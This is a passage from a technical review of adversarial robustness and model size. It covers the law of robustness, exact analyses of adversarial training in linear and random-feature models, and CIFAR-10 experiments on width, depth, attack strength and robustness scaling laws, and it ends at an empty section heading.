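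The table gives the bounds for CIFAR-10 and 10 million parameters, again without constants and logarithms.

| Source | Inputs | Models | Lower bound on $L$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric | $p$ bounded parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | 3.9 |
| Peter | Exponential tails | $p$ bounded parameters, $p$ much larger than $n$ | $n\sqrt d/p$ | 0.28 |
| Wu and colleagues | Any in the unit ball | $p$ bounded parameters | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | 0.07 |
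| Wu and colleagues | Any in the unit ball | Any | $n^{1/d}$ | 1.004 |

Any function that fits labels of $1$ and $-1$ in the unit ball has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because no two inputs are more than 2 apart. Only the first row gives a value noticeably above 1, and including the depth factor for a 20-layer network would reduce it to 0.9. For image data, the case for $nd$ parameters therefore depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has verified for photographs.

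The choice of loss matters less. Bubeck and Sellke already covered bounded losses that change smoothly with the prediction. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the main proof to a family that includes squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The proof uses little more than the fact that, for every loss in this family, the best prediction at each input is the average label.

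### Smoothness as a stand-in for robustness

The law applies only to models that fit some of the noise. A small model whose training error stays at the noise level can be both smooth and accurate, like the least-squares fit on a single coordinate in the earlier regression example. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the need for a large model, and cite supporting experiments by Rice and colleagues. Without label noise, the theorem gives no bound, because the model class might contain a smooth function that is exactly right.

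A large Lipschitz constant also does not imply a large adversarial risk. The constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, but an adversary can use only slopes within reach of a fresh input. Suppose a model equals the true function except for a bump of radius 0.01 at each training input that fits the noisy label. Its slope on a bump is about 100 times the label error. But on a high-dimensional unit sphere, a fresh input is about 1.4 away from every training input, so an adversary with a budget of 1 cannot reach any bump, and the adversarial risk is almost exactly that of the true function. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small, so no similar law holds for the average slope.

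For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant has a further problem. Multiplying the score by 100 makes it 100 times steeper but leaves every decision unchanged. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. They consider a finite class of $e^p$ classifiers, isoperimetric inputs and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class, its stability is at most of order

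$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when $d$ is large and $p$ is at least $n$. With $p=n$ this is $1/\sqrt d$, or about 1.8% of the input's length for CIFAR-10, and keeping the average distance constant takes about $nd$ parameters. This version is closer to adversarial risk because it concerns typical inputs. The model with narrow bumps is consistent with it, since storing the positions of the bumps already takes about $nd$ numbers. But the result is still an upper limit on stability, and a large classifier can fall far below it.

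Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, smoothness and adversarial risk on fresh data are related. *Does Order Matter* addresses this question by comparing adversarial loss on training and fresh data, both measured against noisy labels. If a model fits every label exactly, its adversarial training loss is at most $L^2\varepsilon^2$, while its loss on fresh data is at least $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.25.

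Most of that difference comes from noise in the fresh labels, and even the true function would have a loss of at least 0.25 on fresh data. A large difference therefore does not mean that the model is fragile, and the guaranteed difference is largest for the smoothest models. The paper combines this guaranteed difference with a bound on Rademacher complexity and recovers the order $n^{1/d}$ that Wu and colleagues found.

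A second bound in the paper, for models whose adversarial losses are small on average, depends on the perturbation budget. For a fixed budget, it levels off as the dataset grows, so with enough data it is weaker than $n^{1/d}$. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, so the paper does not show that larger models have lower adversarial risk.

### Linear models stay at $\sqrt n$

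A linear model has one weight per coordinate, so $p=d$ and the law's bound is $\sqrt{nd/d}=\sqrt n$ for any $d$. Each added feature adds both a parameter and a dimension, so a linear model can have far more parameters than training examples and still have only $1/n$ of the $nd$ parameters that a smooth fit requires.

When all directions have equal variance and $d$ is much larger than $n$, the minimum-norm fit matches this bound. Memorising noise adds about $n\sigma^2/T$ to the squared norm, the estimate behind Hao and Zhang's result. For inputs of length about 1, $T=1$, so the norm is about $\sigma\sqrt n$, the law's value for an exact fit. When the labels are random signs, $\sigma=1$, and Bubeck and colleagues give an upper bound of $\sqrt{2n}$. The fit is about as smooth as the law allows for its number of parameters, but it is still easy to attack. With 1,000 such examples, its norm is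 about 32, so shifting an input by 3% of its length can change the output by 1.

Benign overfitting requires unequal variances, which make the law much weaker. In the earlier regression example with 1,000 training examples, the first coordinate has 10,000 times the variance of each of the others. A smooth function of that coordinate alone can vary far more than isoperimetry with a moderate constant would allow, so $\kappa$ is very large. The law's lower bound is inversely proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$ and comes to only about 0.05, while the model's actual norm is about 5. The law still holds, but its bound is too low to reveal the model's fragility, which only the direct calculation shows.

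### More than $nd$ parameters and still fragile

Hao and Zhang's theorems do not refute the law of robustness. A counterexample would be a smooth fit to noisy labels with fewer parameters than the law requires, but their models are steep fits with many parameters. Their linear theorem also does not refute the converse, that $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit, because a linear model has only $d$ parameters.

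Their theorem about wide two-layer networks refutes the converse, at least as a claim about what training finds. In their example with 1,000 training examples, $nd$ is a billion, while a network as wide as the square of the input dimension has about $10^{18}$ parameters. The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then below 0.0001, so the law allows a smooth fit at this size. Yet the fit that gradient descent finds becomes more fragile as the data grow. The fully trained wide networks of Hou and colleagues also become more fragile as the data grow, in fixed dimension.

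Whether extra parameters help can also depend on the architecture. Bombari and colleagues (2023) measured how sensitive two kinds of high-dimensional model are to changes in the input. Models that train only the coefficients of fixed random features remained fragile at every size. Networks described by the neural tangent kernel became robust once they had about $nd$ parameters, provided their activation function gave the same output for $t$ and $-t$, which ReLU does not.

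## Adding random features to an adversarially trained model

In some models simple enough to solve exactly, adversarial training works less well as the model grows, even though its objective rewards using the extra parameters for robustness.

### Exact trade-offs in linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study inputs with independent standard normal coordinates and labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They measure both risks against the noisy labels, which raises the standard risk from $R$ to $M^2=R+\sigma^2$. The adversarial risk is

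$$M^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\|w\|M+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2 .$$

They use this to find the lowest adversarial risk that any linear model can have at each level of standard risk, however much data it learns from. The best weights are always the true weights $w^{\ast}$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The table uses one of their settings, with $\|w^{\ast}\|=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

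| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| True weights × 0.52 (lowest adversarial risk) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |

This trade-off exists only because the adversary may change the true answer. Under label-preserving shifts, the true weights would minimise both risks.

Adversarial training minimises the sum of $(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|)^2$ over the training set. With unlimited data the result is a ridge regression in disguise. Training multiplies the true weights by $1/(1+\rho)$, where the penalty $\rho$ depends on the solution itself:

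$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon A}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{M}{\|w\|} .$$

In the second row of the table, $\rho$ is about 0.93. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) finds the same structure in stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. In this setting, adversarial least squares behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and ridge penalty that both adapt during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression.

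Javanmard and colleagues find that, in the proportional limit, the effect of this penalty depends on the amount of data. With fewer examples than parameters, small and moderate training budgets lower the standard risk. With ten examples per parameter, the standard risk barely changes at first, then rises quickly as the budget grows. Double descent still occurs under adversarial training, but a larger budget moves the peak from $p=n$ to a larger $p$.

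In a large model, a small training budget may have no effect at all. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that when $p>n$, the minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial training loss for every budget up to a threshold. The loss is positive, but the model still fits every unaltered label. If the interpolator is $\sum_i\alpha_ix_i$, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a threshold of

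$$\frac{\|w\|}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|} .$$

The paper finds that the threshold grows with $p/n$. For 1,000 examples in 100,000 dimensions, the threshold is about 2.9, so adversarial training at $\varepsilon=0.5$ returns exactly the same model as ordinary training.

A linear model gains parameters only when its input dimension grows, so these results cannot separate the effect of model size from that of input dimension. In a network with random features, the width can be increased while the inputs stay the same, so the two effects can be studied separately.

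### A two-layer network with random first-layer weights

The main exact result on width comes from Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2024. The data are as before, with a linear true function of length 1 and $d$ input coordinates. The model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^p\theta_j\,\varphi(r_j\cdot x),\qquad \varphi(t)=\max(t,0)-\tfrac1{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

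The directions $r_j$ are fixed random unit vectors, and training adjusts only the $p$ coefficients $\theta_j$. The constant in $\varphi$ makes each unit's average output zero. Training minimises the squared error under the worst shift of each training input with Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the same limit as in testing. In the analysis, $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion.

An adversarial shift of length $\varepsilon$ changes the input of a typical hidden unit by only about $1/\sqrt p$, so it switches almost none of the ReLU units on or off. The network is therefore nearly linear within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, which makes the worst shift easier to find than it would normally be with ReLU units. The largest error at $x$ is close to $|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon S$, where $S$ is the length of the gradient of $f$ at $x$. Hassani and Javanmard prove that $S$ is almost the same at nearly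 every input.

About half of the units are active at any input, so the average gradient is $\hat w=\frac12\sum_j\theta_jr_j$, which is also the linear part of what the network computes. In high dimension, their formulas reduce to

$$S^2\approx\|\hat w\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2,\qquad R\approx\|\hat w-w^{\ast}\|^2+0.091\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The terms in $\|\theta\|^2$ come from the nonlinear part of the random features, which acts like random noise on new inputs. The adversarial risk has the same formula as in linear regression, with $S$ in place of $\|w\|$.

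Hassani and Javanmard also need to know which coefficients training will choose. They first prove that replacing each unit's output with $\frac12r_j\cdot x$ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.30 leaves the limiting adversarial risk unchanged. With this Gaussian equivalence, the problem resembles linear regression on Gaussian features.

### From a random matrix to a few numbers

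The trained coefficients still depend on a random matrix with a row for every example and a column for every feature. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which builds on a 1988 inequality of Yehoram Gordon, replaces such a matrix by two random vectors. It applies to problems of the form

$$\min_\theta\max_u\;u\cdot X\theta+\psi(\theta,u),$$

where $X$ has independent standard normal entries. A regression loss takes this form if one treats the training errors as separate variables and uses $u$ to enforce that they equal $y-X\theta$. The theorem compares it with

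$$\min_\theta\max_u\;\|\theta\|\,g\cdot u+\|u\|\,h\cdot\theta+\psi(\theta,u),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are independent standard normal vectors. Suppose $\psi$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $u$, and both variables range over bounded convex sets. The probability that the first optimum differs from a given number by more than $t$ is then at most twice the corresponding probability for the second. If the optimum of the simpler problem settles on a value as the dimensions grow, so does the original one.

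The second problem is much easier to solve. For example, the smallest factor by which an $n\times p$ matrix $X$ stretches a vector is the minimum over unit vectors $\theta$ of the maximum over unit vectors $u$ of $u\cdot X\theta$. In the second problem, $u$ points along $g$ and $\theta$ points opposite to $h$, so the value is $\|g\|-\|h\|\approx\sqrt n-\sqrt p$, which is 15.8 for a 1,000 by 250 matrix. The comparison guarantees only a lower bound here because unit vectors do not form a convex set, but the bound is accurate for large matrices.

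In adversarial training, the simpler problem depends on $\theta$ and $u$ only through a few lengths and inner products. Javanmard and colleagues reduce linear regression to an optimisation over five numbers, and Hassani and Javanmard do the same for the random-feature network. Their predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent with only 100 input coordinates and 300 examples.

### Adversarial risk at different widths

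The table gives the results that Hassani and Javanmard report for different budgets. The last three rows are for $n=3d$.

| Budget and label noise | Adversarial risk as the network widens |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ close to 0 | Peaks at $p=n$, then falls and is lowest at infinite width |
| $\varepsilon\le0.5$, no noise | Lowest at a finite width above $n$, then rises |
| $\varepsilon\le0.05$, $\sigma^2=0.5$ | Similar to the previous row |
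| $\varepsilon\ge1$ | Rises to a peak beyond $p=n$, then falls, but stays above the risk of always predicting zero |

More data per input coordinate can make small networks preferable. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one of the plotted noise levels, the risk rises with width over the whole range when $n/d$ is 100 or 1,000.

With $\sigma^2=0.5$ and the last row's budget of $\varepsilon=1$, even a linear model that knew $w^{\ast}$ could beat the zero predictor by less than 0.1%, because a shift of length 1 along $w^{\ast}$ changes the true answer by 1, its standard deviation. So although the last row looks like the worst failure, the results for weak attacks are better evidence that width does harm, since a good model can do much better than the zero predictor there.

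### Why width helps ordinary training and harms adversarial training

A very wide network can fit every training label in two ways. It can learn the true linear function through $\hat w$, or leave $\hat w$ at zero and memorise the labels using only the nonlinear part of its units. Memorising requires $\|\theta\|^2\approx11\,n(1+\sigma^2)/p$, which shrinks as the network widens because each unit has to contribute less.

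Ordinary training finds the exact fit with the smallest $\|\theta\|$. Learning the linear function adds about $4(d/p)\|\hat w\|^2$ to $\|\theta\|^2$, and this amount also shrinks in proportion to $1/p$. The balance between learning and memorising therefore stops changing at large widths. On fresh inputs, the network predicts like a ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and for $n=3d$ it keeps about 85% of the true weights.

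Adversarial training penalises the slope $S$ instead. The linear part contributes $\|\hat w\|^2$ to $S^2$ at every width, but pure memorisation contributes only

$$\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2\approx2.75\,(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac np .$$

A network that memorises every label has an average adversarial training loss of $\varepsilon^2$ times this amount. No network can have a loss below $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2$, so the best one must satisfy

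$$\|\hat w\|^2\le2.75\,(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac np .$$

The budget cancels out of the bound on $\|\hat w\|$. With $\sigma^2=0.5$ and 100 units per example, $\|\hat w\|$ is at most 0.20, so the norm of the learned weights is at most a fifth of the norm of the true weights. As the width grows further, the network fits nearly every attacked training example while its predictions on new inputs tend to zero.

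The adversarial risk therefore tends to $1+\sigma^2$ at any positive budget, which fits the reported behaviour at large widths, so the first row of the results table holds only for ordinary training. Hassani and Javanmard plotted that case with a budget slightly above zero, and by this argument such a curve must eventually rise.

The next table compares the two training methods at infinite width, using the same formulas with $n=3d$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$. The last column is the lowest risk that any linear model can achieve given the direction of $w^{\ast}$.

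| $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, adversarial training nearly doubles the adversarial risk. These figures are for the exact minimum of the training loss, which gradient descent may not reach if it stops early.

The result is compatible with the law of robustness. When the inputs are rescaled to length 1, the memorising network's typical slope is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the order of the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. But a network that fits the training labels smoothly can still be useless on new inputs.

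### Three kinds of error in classification

For classifiers, the effect of size also depends on which errors one counts. Vilucchio and colleagues compare three:

- The *robust error* is the adversarial risk when the adversary may use any shift within the budget.
- The *consistent robust error* is the adversarial risk under label-preserving shifts only.
- The *consistent boundary error* is the share of fresh inputs that the model gets right until a label-preserving shift makes it wrong.

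The consistent robust error is the ordinary error rate plus the consistent boundary error. For a linear classifier and Euclidean shifts, restricting the adversary to label-preserving attacks has the same effect as reducing its budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon\|w_\perp\|/\|w\|$, where $w_\perp$ is the component of the model's weights $w$ perpendicular to the true weights.

To study the effect of model size, Vilucchio and colleagues let $d$ hidden variables determine the label and give the model $p$ observed features. When $p\ge d$, the first $d$ features are the hidden variables plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. The total amount of noise stays the same as $p$ grows, so each informative feature becomes less noisy. The adversary perturbs the hidden variables, so it cannot affect the pure-noise features. They train the model adversarially and choose the training budget and a ridge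 penalty to minimise the error they are studying. Hassani and Javanmard make neither adjustment.

As $p/n$ grows over a moderate range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error rise slightly, while the consistent robust error falls. (One sentence in the paper is ambiguous about which error falls, but the captions and a later experiment support this reading.) More training data lowers all three errors. The best number of features depends on the amount of data.

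The two consistent errors can move in opposite directions because a more accurate model makes more correct predictions that an adversary can overturn. Suppose extra features lower the ordinary error rate from 30% to 20% but raise the boundary error, the share of inputs on which the adversary overturns a correct prediction, from 10% to 12%. The consistent robust error, which is the sum of the two, then falls from 40% to 32%.

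Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the comparison with a trained two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units. They used 1,000 hidden variables, 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. The attack could shift the hidden variables by about 5% of their length. All three errors moved in the same directions as in the theory, so the pattern is not limited to linear classifiers. The experiment did not test wider networks, because all the added parameters were connections to new input features.

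They also ran experiments on images of handwritten zeros and ones, and of sandals and ankle boots. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on $n/d$. These tests are partly artificial. To know which shifts preserve the label, they took the labels from a linear classifier that they had trained on random features of the images, and gave the model noisy versions of those features.

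### The limit of extreme size

Vilucchio and colleagues also state that both trends reverse when $p/n$ becomes extremely large and $n/d$ stays fixed. With logistic loss, Euclidean attacks and $\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon\sqrt d$, their formulas give

$$\text{consistent robust error}\to\Phi(\tilde\varepsilon),\qquad \text{consistent boundary error}\to\Phi(\tilde\varepsilon)-\tfrac12 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The first error approaches its limit from below, so it eventually rises, while the second eventually falls.

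The difference between the two limits is the ordinary error rate, so the proposition implies that an extremely large model does no better than guessing. This conflicts with the data model, in which, as $p$ grows, the noise in the $d$ informative features vanishes and the pure-noise features have almost no effect on fresh predictions. The model therefore reduces to a penalised linear classifier trained on nearly clean hidden variables. With squared loss, $n=3d$ and no added penalty, its ordinary error rate would tend to about 15%. Logistic loss would change the number but would not reduce the classifier to guessing. The discrepancy probably comes from a missing factor of $\sqrt{p/d}$ in the paper's equation for the alignment between the trained and true weights. Simulations support the trends at moderate $p/n$, but the reversal needs a corrected proof.

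### What "more parameters hurt" means

In the classification problem, whether extra features help depends on how error is measured. Over the moderate range, they slightly increase the number of correct predictions that an adversary can overturn, but they reduce the total number of mistakes under label-preserving attack. The extra features also carry cleaner information, so the improvement cannot be attributed to parameter count alone.

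In the random-feature network, the damage at large widths comes from the training method, and a different error measure would not remove it. At infinite width with $n=3d$, $\sigma^2=0.5$ and label-preserving shifts of up to 0.1, the adversarially trained network predicts zero, so its risk against the true function is 1. An ordinarily trained network with the same width and random features has a risk of about 0.22. The claim that more parameters hurt therefore applies here to exact minimisation of the adversarial training loss, not to wide networks in general.

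## Image classifiers and language models of growing size

Exact adversarial training works less well as the random-feature network widens, but the first experiments on images suggested the opposite. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial training fails in very small networks and succeeds in larger ones. Later experiments found that the benefit of further size is modest and depends on how the larger network is trained, and that a weak attack can exaggerate it.

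### Networks too small for adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for handwritten digits, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. (A filter is a small pattern detector applied across the whole image.) They doubled the network's size repeatedly and trained each version on images altered by projected gradient descent, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks learned to classify attacked digits, and the adversarial training loss kept falling as they grew.

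A robust classifier may need a larger network because it has to separate not just the training points but the boxes of permitted changes around them, which can take a much more complicated boundary. Extra size may also help training find a robust solution even when a smaller network could represent it. In one robust digit network, the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those did little more than apply a threshold to the pixels.

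The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a residual network with a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The one-step attack changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and the 20-step attack is projected gradient descent.

| Training | Network | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
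| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Against the one-step attack | Narrow | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Against the one-step attack | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Against projected gradient descent | Narrow | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Against projected gradient descent | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

In the last two rows, the extra width adds 7.9 percentage points of standard accuracy but only 2.1 points under the 20-step attack. Accuracy under attack is 55% of standard accuracy in the narrow network and 52% in the wide one, so the attack overturns a slightly larger share of the wide network's correct answers. The wide network still does better under attack because it is right more often to begin with.

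### When width and depth reduce robustness

A network is right under attack only if it classifies the original image correctly and keeps the same answer for every permitted change to that image. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated these two conditions in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. They define perturbation stability as the share of images on which the answer never changes, whether it is right or wrong.

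One study trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training in which $\lambda$ sets how heavily changes in the network's output under attack are penalised. The original TRADES paper suggested $\lambda=6$, and researchers commonly tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and then used the same value for wide ones.

| Relative width | $\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under attack |
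|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At $\lambda=6$, stability falls with width, and the widest network is no more robust than the middle one. With the best penalty for each width, the widest network is the most robust, though the last doubling of width adds less than one point. Plain adversarial training follows the same pattern. Much of the apparent harm from width therefore comes from a penalty that is too weak for the wider network. Hassani and Javanmard's theory of the random-feature network does not include adjusting the penalty to the width, so it does not predict how a wide network would perform with a suitable penalty.

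Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. For very wide networks described by the neural tangent kernel, they prove an upper bound on the steepness of the loss that grows as the square root of the width. Their measurements are better evidence, because an upper bound can rise without the steepness rising. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the wider networks generally had a steeper loss around the training images.

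Robustness also depends on where the parameters are placed. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of a standard network with three stages. They adversarially trained 125 versions on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks of layers per stage. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, accuracy under attack differed by up to about 6 points. The five most robust networks all had a short final stage, and the standard design, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th.

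Narrowing the final stage had a similar effect. Huang and colleagues then scaled the width of this improved design up and down, so that each network in the table has four times as many parameters as the one above it.

| Parameters | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 4.3 million | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 17 million | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 68 million | 88.1 | 55.4 |

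Larger networks are still more robust, but the last two increases in size together add only 1.3 points. The network with 4.3 million parameters was already more robust than the standard design, which has about ten times as many and reached roughly 52%. All the networks in the table have far more parameters than there are training images (50,000), so overparameterisation alone does not determine how robust a network is. The parameter count that the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit is not a useful guide to these differences either, because it does not depend on where in the network the parameters are.

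### Attacks that miss errors

Because an attack can miss errors, the measured figure is

$$\text{measured risk}=\text{true adversarial risk}\times\text{share of vulnerable inputs on which the attack succeeds}.$$

If an attack's success rate on vulnerable inputs changes with model size, comparing measured adversarial risk across sizes is misleading. Suppose a small and a large network both have a true adversarial risk of 60%. An attack that succeeds on 95% of the small network's vulnerable inputs and 80% of the large one's gives measured risks of 57% and 48%. The large network looks 9 percentage points more robust, although its true risk is the same.

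Projected gradient descent can miss a nearby error when a network is very confident. The usual training loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and its slope with respect to the score for that class is $-(1-q)$. If $q$ is within $10^{-8}$ of 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope to zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow and stays where it started. If larger networks are more confident, this failure affects them more. An attack that compares the scores of different classes directly can avoid the problem.

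*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), an early comparison, reports that networks with more filters better resisted attacks based on the gradient of the training loss, but remained vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective. It concludes that the extra capacity brought no real robustness. Mądry and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which their narrow network trained against the one-step attack correctly classified 90.9% of images under that attack and none under the 20-step one.

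A difference of a point or two between architectures may also depend on which attack is used, even when the attacks are reasonably strong. Huang and colleagues compared their redesigned network with a standard one of about the same size. With plain adversarial training, the new design led by 2.3 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. With TRADES, it led by about 1.6 points under both.

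AutoAttack combines three gradient-based methods with a gradient-free random search. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test because, in a large comparison, it found more errors than the original evaluations for almost all the defences. RobustBench also restricts the entry of defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop inside the model, on the grounds that these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It invites researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models.

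Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, asked whether failed attacks explain why earlier papers disagreed about how network size affects robustness. They warn that a network can seem robust because the attack failed to find its errors, and that earlier comparisons of large and small networks had not checked for this. They trained ten widths each of a fully connected and a convolutional network for handwritten digits and a residual network for CIFAR-10, all without adversarial examples. They attacked 1,000 test images at a range of budgets with projected gradient descent, repeated the test with AutoAttack, and ran a tool that checks for six known signs of a failed attack.

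The larger networks were more robust in all three families, and robustness kept improving even where extra width no longer improved standard accuracy. AutoAttack gave the same trend and the tool detected no sign of failure, so known attack failures are unlikely to explain the advantage of large networks under ordinary training, although the tool cannot detect failures that nobody has described yet. Gupta and colleagues also estimated how steep the networks were near test images. Among the fully connected and residual networks, the more robust ones tended to be less steep.

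Their result concerns relative robustness over a range of budgets and does not mean that a large ordinary network is safe. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified only 3.5% of attacked images.

Some reports that larger models are more robust do not use a worst-case attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that, across many vision models, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of its attacks by about 13 points on average. That average covers random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions. A model can withstand these and still fail when an adversary searches for the worst change, as the linear examples showed.

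### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from model size and the amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images from several generators. They used almost every image only once per network, which limits robust overfitting.

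With $p$ parameters, $n$ training images and a perfect image generator, one of their laws gives a test loss of

$$\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{n^{0.23}}+0.48 .$$

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and the third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can remove. Worse generators raise the floor. The loss combines standard and adversarial error, and accuracy under attack is about $1.26-0.75\times\text{loss}$. The next table applies the law to the best generator in the study, except in the last row.

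| Parameters | Training images | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 10 million | 58% |
| 53 million | 10 million | 63% |
| 316 million | 10 million | 65% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 71% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 74% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited, from a perfect generator | 90% |

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. With 10 million images, even a network of unlimited size would reach only about 70%.

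The amount of computation grows in proportion to the product of $p$ and $n$, and the ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Under the law, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to increase parameters and images at nearly the same rate. By this standard, the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. A larger network can therefore be less robust simply because its size leaves too little computation for training on more images.

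Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, drawn from about 300 million distinct artificial ones and the original training set. Its accuracy was 93.68% on ordinary test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, close to the law's prediction. It has only slightly more parameters than distinct training images, so it is barely overparameterised, unlike most models in the earlier theory.

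The predicted ceiling of 90% is less certain than the predictions for networks that were feasible to train. A second formula in the paper has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. Reaching human performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times what the paper's best network used. The law also covers only one family of networks and one training method, so a better design could have a different ceiling.

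### Images that people misread too

To find out why the law predicts a ceiling below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of their group and GPT-4 classified these images. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, and each did considerably better on the original versions. If people would also correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

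Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attacked image no longer clearly shows its labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. A change of 8/255 per pixel therefore does not always preserve an image's label, although researchers usually assume it does. Attacks on a robust network may have to alter what the image shows, because changes that people would not notice no longer fool the network.

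| Test images | Best network | Best network plus human answers on its errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.5% | 96.5% |

Excluding the invalid images lowers the network's adversarial risk from 26% to about 21%, so most of the risk remains. The human figures come from attacks aimed at the network. An adversary who could search for each person's own errors might lower these figures further, so the close match between the human result and the law's ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The paper acknowledges that three colleagues are a small sample.

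### The remaining gap on standard benchmarks

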